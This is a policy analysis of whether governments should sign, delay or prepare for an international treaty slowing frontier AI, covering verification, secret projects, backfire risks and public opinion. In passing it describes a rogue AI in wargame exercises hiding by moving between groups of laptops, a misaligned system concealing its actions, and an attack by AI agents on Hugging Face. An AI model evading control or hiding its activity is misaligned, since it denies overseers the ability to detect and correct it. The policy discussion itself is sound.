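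Better algorithms help such projects catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10% of the leader's chips would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If one project somehow gathered all the rest, it would take about four years to catch up. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would be running experiments, though automated research could speed up progress again.

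Even governments that fear AI might keep working on it in secret. If the United States cannot check whether China has stopped research on algorithms, it may assume China has not and continue its own. Carlsmith warns that a race could then resume in algorithms alone, even if limits on chips are effective.

In about four of the AI Futures Project's roughly 100 exercises, a rogue AI frightened the major powers into shutting down most data centres. The United States, China or both then ran a secret project on smuggled chips, while the AI hid by moving between groups of laptops. The organisers ran out of time before these exercises reached an outcome.

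Kokotajlo replies that if a secret project is dangerous, an open race is even more dangerous. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's largest data centres could do it in a few months. Anyone who fears secret projects should so raise their estimates of both R0 and RF. This is a good argument for having some treaty, but a weaker one for a long halt, because a halt stops the large projects and gives the hidden one time to catch up.

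Under Plan A, the declared projects keep advancing so they can stay ahead of a hidden one. They should not go too fast, because the hidden project is probably stealing from them. Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters, so that a thief with few chips would gain little. Negotiators could also make a treaty explicitly cover military laboratories.

### Weak treaties and false confidence

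A weak agreement could do harm by making people think the problem is under control. After the signing, legislators might turn to other matters, and companies might cite the treaty as a reason not to regulate them further. If someone proposed a stronger treaty, diplomats might reply that they should first give the existing one a chance. This can happen only if the treaty appears to do more than it does. An incident hotline is fairly safe in this respect, since few people would mistake it for a limit on AI.

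False confidence can also arise when everyone keeps the treaty. Under Plan A, Kokotajlo most fears that regulators will approve a dangerous AI system because they wrongly believe it is safe. He thinks this is most likely in the early years, before regulators have gained experience. Nobody would have cheated, so the extra danger belongs in RH. The approval might even make matters worse if other countries relied on it.

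Supporters of imperfect agreements expect them to improve. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that worse versions of Plan A "can bootstrap into better ones", because verification and openness achieve a good deal on their own. Nate Soares, who would prefer a full shutdown, doubts that Plan A would work as written. But he doesn't consider trying it completely fatal, because he thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

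The ozone treaties went from a research agreement to binding cuts within two years. Greenblatt and Soares both assume that governments would learn something from the first agreement, but they would learn very little from a pledge without inspections or reporting. A modest first treaty should therefore require its members to publish information, and it should list the dangers it doesn't cover and set a date for reviewing its limits.

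A clumsy treaty could also make a better one harder to get. Carlsmith warns that badly designed or executed limits could provoke a backlash or divide people along party lines without making AI safer. If early limits raised prices or closed laboratories for no visible benefit, voters might reject later ones even after the danger had become clear.

### Rules that outlast their purpose

Some rules would be mistaken from the start. A cap on computing power encourages companies to find methods that need less of it, and if Kokotajlo is right about new kinds of AI, those methods may be more dangerous than the large models the cap prevents. Other rules would work well at first but last too long. For example, a halt could continue after it should have ended because one government vetoed lifting it.

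Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence, partly because a safe one might greatly reduce other threats to the world's survival, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He uses a rough figure of 0.1% a year for the risk from these threats. If a halt lowers the risk from AI by 6 percentage points, as in the running illustration, and a safe superintelligence would have removed all the other threats, those threats would cancel the benefit of the halt after 60 years. At 0.3% a year, which is possible if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, they would cancel it after 20.

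These figures easily allow for a pause of a few years, but they count against keeping a halt until someone produces a formal proof of safety or almost everyone agrees. Carlsmith thinks governments should instead compare how much risk another year of waiting would remove with how much it would add. He favours approving development one stage at a time, with the restrictions still in force at each new stage. Regulators would make many smaller decisions, and any one mistake would be easier to correct than a mistaken worldwide ban.

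### The channels compared

| How it backfires | What it requires | Safeguard | Also happens without a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side is restrained while the other cheats or leaves | Slow detection and a slow restart | Matching steps; release for all members after a confirmed violation | Yes, if one country regulates alone |
| Progress rebounds after a collapse | A stock of unused chips and banned methods | Limits on new chips; a tested way to shut down new data centres | Only partly, because companies use new chips as they arrive |
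| Power concentrates or surveillance spreads | One body both approves and controls AI, or inspectors read private data | Divided oversight, published research, expiring access to data | Yes, through the winner of a race or a national project |
| Work moves to secret or careless developers | Enough untraced chips and leaked methods | Chip tracking; coverage of military laboratories | Yes |
| A weak treaty creates false confidence or a backlash | A text that promises more than it does | Reporting duties and a review date | Yes, through voluntary pledges |
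| Bad rules persist and benefits are lost | A veto on changes, or a standard nobody can meet | Approval in stages and regular reviews | Partly, through national laws, though these bind only one country |

A danger that would exist without a treaty counts against the treaty only to the extent that the treaty makes it worse. Hendrycks and colleagues expect unrestrained AI development to upset the balance of power and put capable AI hackers and virologists within reach of terrorists. Militaries can run secret AI projects with or without a treaty, and a company that wins an open race could hold more power than any inspectorate. Listing these dangers only under RF or c makes the agreement look worse than it is.

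A treaty would create three dangers almost by itself: a large stock of chips held back from their most dangerous use, each side's power to wreck the other's economy, and a worldwide ban that nobody can lift. All three depend on choices that negotiators can make differently.

Suppose that half of all failures come early and leave the danger at 10%. Another 30% come late, after chips have accumulated, and raise it to 20%. The remaining 20% involve secret cheating and raise it to 15%. The average danger after a failure, RF, is then 14%. With RH at 4% and c at 1%, the agreement needs a 50% chance of holding to be worthwhile. If limits on new chips cut the danger after a late collapse to 12%, RF falls to 11.6% and the required chance falls to 34%.

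## Whether to sign now, wait or prepare

The examples so far have treated signing as a one-time choice. A government can also delay the choice and use the time to watch events or build what an agreement would need.

| Course | What governments learn | What they give up | What they may be unable to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now | Whether the other side admits inspectors and keeps its word | Some benefits of faster AI, possibly for years | Secrets that inspectors have seen; a lead that a rival has closed |
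| Wait for evidence | How fast AI improves and whether safety methods keep up | Time in which limits could have reduced the danger | A catastrophe; stolen or published methods; chips that nobody tracked |
| Prepare | What inspectors can detect and what the other side would accept | Money, specialists' time, and the protection of limits in the meantime | Knowledge of how the checks work, which a cheat could use |

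Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments delay a treaty, the more likely it is that AI will speed up its own development and that chips will spread beyond today's few suppliers. Some of these changes would make reliable monitoring impossible. Anthropic reported in June that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every four months and had reached 12 hours with a model from early 2026. After two more years at that rate, it would be about 770 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work.

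There are also reasons not to hurry. According to a research agenda on pacing AI, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, later limits might be more efficient because AI tools could help to target them. It adds that mistaken rules are hard to remove, and gives nuclear power as an example.

### A two-period example

Suppose a government thinks the danger without an agreement is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, which averages to the 10% in the running example. As before, an agreement that holds removes 60% of the danger, one that fails increases it by 30%, and c is 1 percentage point. If the agreement has a 60% chance of holding, signing removes 24% of the danger on average. After subtracting c, signing gains 3.3 percentage points if the danger is 18% but loses about half a point if it is 2%.

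Signing today is therefore worth 1.4 points on average. If the government waits, learns the true figure and signs only if it is 18%, it has an even chance of gaining 3.3 points, or 1.7 points on average. Waiting is slightly better because the government never signs a treaty it doesn't need.

This advantage disappears if catastrophe may come before the evidence does. A later agreement can reduce only the danger that remains, so signing now is better if more than about 12% of the danger falls in the waiting period.

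The evidence must also be reliable enough to change the decision. If it pointed to the right figure only 80% of the time, waiting for it would gain nothing. The government should sign even after a reassuring result, because a one-in-five chance of an 18% danger would still outweigh the downsides of signing. In this example, evidence is worth waiting for only if it is right more than 86% of the time. Current safety tests may fall well short of that, since METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

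So far the example assumes that inspectors already have the tools they need. Suppose instead that an agreement signed without tested tools has only a 40% chance of holding, and that building the tools takes the whole waiting period and costs the equivalent of 0.1 points. The table gives the average gain in percentage points, compared with never signing:

| | Sign now | Wait | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
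| Tools exist; all the danger comes later | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Tools exist; 20% of the danger comes during the wait | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Tools take the whole wait to build; 20% of the danger comes during it | −0.4 | 0 | 1.1 |

In the last case, a government that waits without preparing gains nothing, because even if it learns that the danger is 18%, the only agreement available is too likely to fail. Preparing is better than doing nothing as long as less than about 70% of the danger falls in the waiting period.

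*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows the same pattern in an exercise on cutting carbon emissions. The value of waiting grows with how much new evidence narrows the uncertainty about warming, but a large enough penalty for acting late cancels that value. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better if learning is slow and tipping points may come soon.

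*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies adopting AI and adds the option of a small trial. The trial is worth paying for only because it leaves the company better able to use the technology later. The paper also cites a warning that waiting preserves an option only if the right to choose later is credible. This is a serious problem for a treaty because the United States cannot sign alone. It can sign in 2028 only if China still wants an agreement, and China may want one less as it catches up.

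In Gan's model of a company under a risk ceiling, the best time to pause depends on similar considerations. Safety research may be more productive later, but a late pause cannot undo the danger people have already faced. A pause also stops only the danger from building stronger models, not the danger from running existing ones, so governments that wait until dangerous models are in use will get less from one.

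Gan's figures also suggest what better evidence could be worth. If a regulator knew that safety research was as productive as the main scenario assumes, the cheapest policy of this type would cost customers 4.1% of five years of AI services, compared with 13% under the more cautious policy described earlier.

### Proposals for preparing

The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. One company could pause immediately, but that would mostly change who is in front. Developers in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a joint pause, what ends it and who judges. The institute promised research and meetings on these points but did not propose answers. It noted that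 earlier verification regimes took decades to build and said there isn't that much time now.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has made 23 more specific recommendations. It proposes defining in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers. IFP does not think automation is advanced enough yet to justify this. It favours early measures that would cost little, or bring other benefits, even if the danger proves small.

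Much of the plan concerns verification. Barely 50 people worldwide work on it, by what IFP calls an optimistic measure. IFP wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to lead a consortium with industry to build test clusters and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. It also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use small clusters. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

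Such a contest could provide the first real measurements of d, the chance of catching a cheat in time. If teams got away with 40 of 100 violations, d at declared sites would be at most 60%. A d of 60% would deter cheating in Gan's example of a pause, which required 32%, but not in the earlier starting example, which required 67%. The contest wouldn't measure detection at undeclared sites, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to improve their search for hidden chips.

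IFP's precedent is Project Vela, the American programme for detecting nuclear tests. It began in 1959, so engineers were already at work when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The first Vela satellites launched a week after the treaty took effect.

IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to draft common guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, and to discuss which verification tools each country would accept and whether the other side or a third party should do the checking. This preparation would commit neither government to a limit. IFP warns that without better verification tools, a reliable agreement would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, and pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

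IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It believes that these and other measures could, at best, extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years, which would leave more time to prepare. It also expects the extra leverage to help in negotiations, but offers little evidence that the leverage would outweigh Beijing's resentment.

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy starts from the view that nobody can yet tell which policy is best. According to Clark, RAND describes seven possible strategies, from market-led acceleration to a verified global moratorium. The choice among them depends on five unknowns:

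- how near the danger is
- whether people can coexist with very advanced AI
- whether states can cooperate to restrain it
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can suppress other countries' programmes

RAND recommends that, in the meantime, the United States invest in safety research, verification, better information about computing power, and emergency plans. Another RAND study, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes a strategy that is also meant to preserve choices without winning the race or slowing it.

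Keeping options open is sensible, but at some point preparing for one makes another harder. A government that wants to be able to dominate AI will hide its best work and keep chips from its rival, whereas one that wants to be able to join a moratorium has to let that rival see what it is doing.

Scher and colleagues want a global halt and include a staged path to it from the present. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a US-China agreement without global enforcement would last until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. The two powers could therefore begin by themselves, but would soon need other countries to join. Checks could also develop in stages. Inspectors would first have continuing physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant devices would later allow more uses of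 AI with fewer inspections.

A staged agreement lets each government test the other before the stakes are high. But good conduct in the easy early stages is only weak evidence that a government would comply with a halt, as Downs's warning about shallow treaties implies. The early stages are most useful if they include something that a government planning to cheat would dislike, such as foreign inspectors in a working data centre.

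### A Chinese assessment

*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre, gives a sceptical Chinese response to the June proposal. It points out that there are no agreed standards for verifying a pause and no independent body to do it. Developers update frontier models every few weeks or months, so the technology would probably pass through several generations during negotiations. The paper also says that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups would remain outside any deal.

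They also question Anthropic's motives. The company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before it published the proposal, and soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. It had also reportedly sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. The authors conclude that no state is inclined to restrict itself voluntarily, and that company initiatives without state enforcement could become tools of international rivalry.

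The assessment is not an official Chinese position, and it appeared before the autumn's summits. Its objection about small developers is weak for now, because most of them lack the chips. Its point about slow negotiations is stronger, and is a reason to start work on definitions and tools in advance. Its complaint about state enforcement also supports an agreement between governments.

Americans likewise suspect China of using safety to gain an advantage. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, observed that Anthropic's June paper never mentions China, and argued that Beijing is interested in safeguards largely because they would reduce the American lead. A trial in which each country opened one data centre to the other's inspectors would be a low-stakes way to test both sides' suspicions.

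### Negotiating before the terms are clear

Some treaty advocates reject the objection that nobody knows what an AI treaty would contain. Negotiators often start with a shared goal and work out the rules as they go. In trade talks, for example, each country arrives with industries it wants to protect and learns the others' limits by bargaining. It is therefore too early to say that China or the United States would never agree. Many treaties also have procedures for updating their rules after signature.

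On this view, clearer wording at the start would not have saved the pandemic agreement, because its negotiators never shared a goal. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have the definite goal of ensuring that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe.

This is a good reply to people who want a finished text before talks begin. But the goal is the advocates' own, and the United States and China have so far promised only to exchange views. Even a shared goal may not be enough. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed eliminating nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about how, and they did not conclude the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968.

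Critics such as the R Street Institute fear that talks will gradually lead to a bad commitment. Governments could reduce that risk by limiting the first talks to definitions, incidents and verification trials, and by ruling out binding limits until the verification tools have passed those trials. If the tools will take a year or two to build anyway, this restriction would barely delay binding limits. Refusing to talk is also risky, because negotiators who first meet in a crisis will have less time to notice a bad clause.

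### What a warning incident would do

Many people expect governments to act only after an AI system causes serious harm. The discovery of the ozone hole sped up a good treaty, but the science and a framework convention were already in place. Much less would be in place if an AI accident happened in 2027.

The American government has already shown that it can act abruptly. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from every customer, according to Fudan University. The order restricted who could use the models but did not address automated research inside the company, the danger Anthropic had described eight days earlier.

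A crisis tends to produce rules about whatever has just gone wrong. After a cyberattack, governments might restrict model releases while secret research continued. IFP expects the public and political leaders to demand action if serious harm occurs, and it fears crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. Clark reports that the pacing agenda also warns of "improvised reactions" by institutions that outlast their use.

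Smaller incidents may also fail to lead to rules. This summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face helped prompt calls for a slowdown, but no government imposed one. And the worst danger might come without warning if a misaligned system hid what it was doing.

A warning incident would therefore be more useful to governments that had already agreed how to respond. They could specify in advance which events would trigger an inspection or a temporary limit, who would investigate, and when the limit would expire. They would still have to adapt the plan after an incident, but they would not have to create institutions while arguing about what happened.

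### What the public wants

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, the figure for "too quickly" was 76%, and among Republicans it was 54%. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults in September and had a margin of error of 2.9 points.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans surveyed said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with countries such as China. This weakens the claim that voters would punish a president for easing the AI race.

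But the published results include no question about a treaty, a pause or foreign inspectors. People who think AI is moving too fast may want their jobs protected, and may oppose letting Chinese officials into American data centres. The poll also let people call several aims important without choosing between them. The interviews took place from 24 to 28 September, during and just after Xi's visit and two weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown, when AI was unusually prominent in the news. The poll covered only Americans, so it is not evidence about opinion in China.

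Public distrust may be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than lack of concern about AI. AP-NORC found that 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only 31% approved of Trump's handling of it. A president could probably find support for the general aim of slowing AI development, but would still have to persuade the public to accept particular terms.

### Signs to watch for

Governments could decide now which developments would change their minds. These are some that outsiders could observe, at least in part:

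| | Favours signing | Favours waiting and preparing | Favours walking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI does most AI research without human direction, or outside evaluators can no longer rule out catastrophic harm | Models remain too weak for such harm, and tests reliably find faults that evaluators have planted | Safety methods keep working on much more capable models |
| Verification | Monitors catch most cheats in open contests, and investigators have traced nearly all chips | Prototypes are improving, with working versions expected soon | Cheats keep winning, or the text limits something that inspectors cannot measure |
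| The other side | It admits inspectors to a trial site and reports its own accidents | It staffs the incident channel and sends engineers to talks | It refuses all inspection, or seeks only access to chips |
| The text | It frees every member after a confirmed violation and has a workable way to change the limits | Important definitions and exit conditions are still open | It restrains only one side in practice, or nobody can lift it |

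The signs may conflict, and the choice is hardest if strong evidence of danger appears before verification works. In the two-period example, an agreement with only a 40% chance of holding loses 0.4 points when the danger is 10%, breaks even at about 17% and gains 1.4 points at 40%. A government that comes to see the danger as high could therefore be right to sign an agreement that it should reject today. It would do best to choose limits that are simple to inspect, such as switching off whole data centres, even though these cost more.

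A government can reject a bad draft and still continue preparing. If it rejects the draft because nobody could verify compliance, it has even more reason to keep funding the engineers working on verification and to keep the incident channel open.
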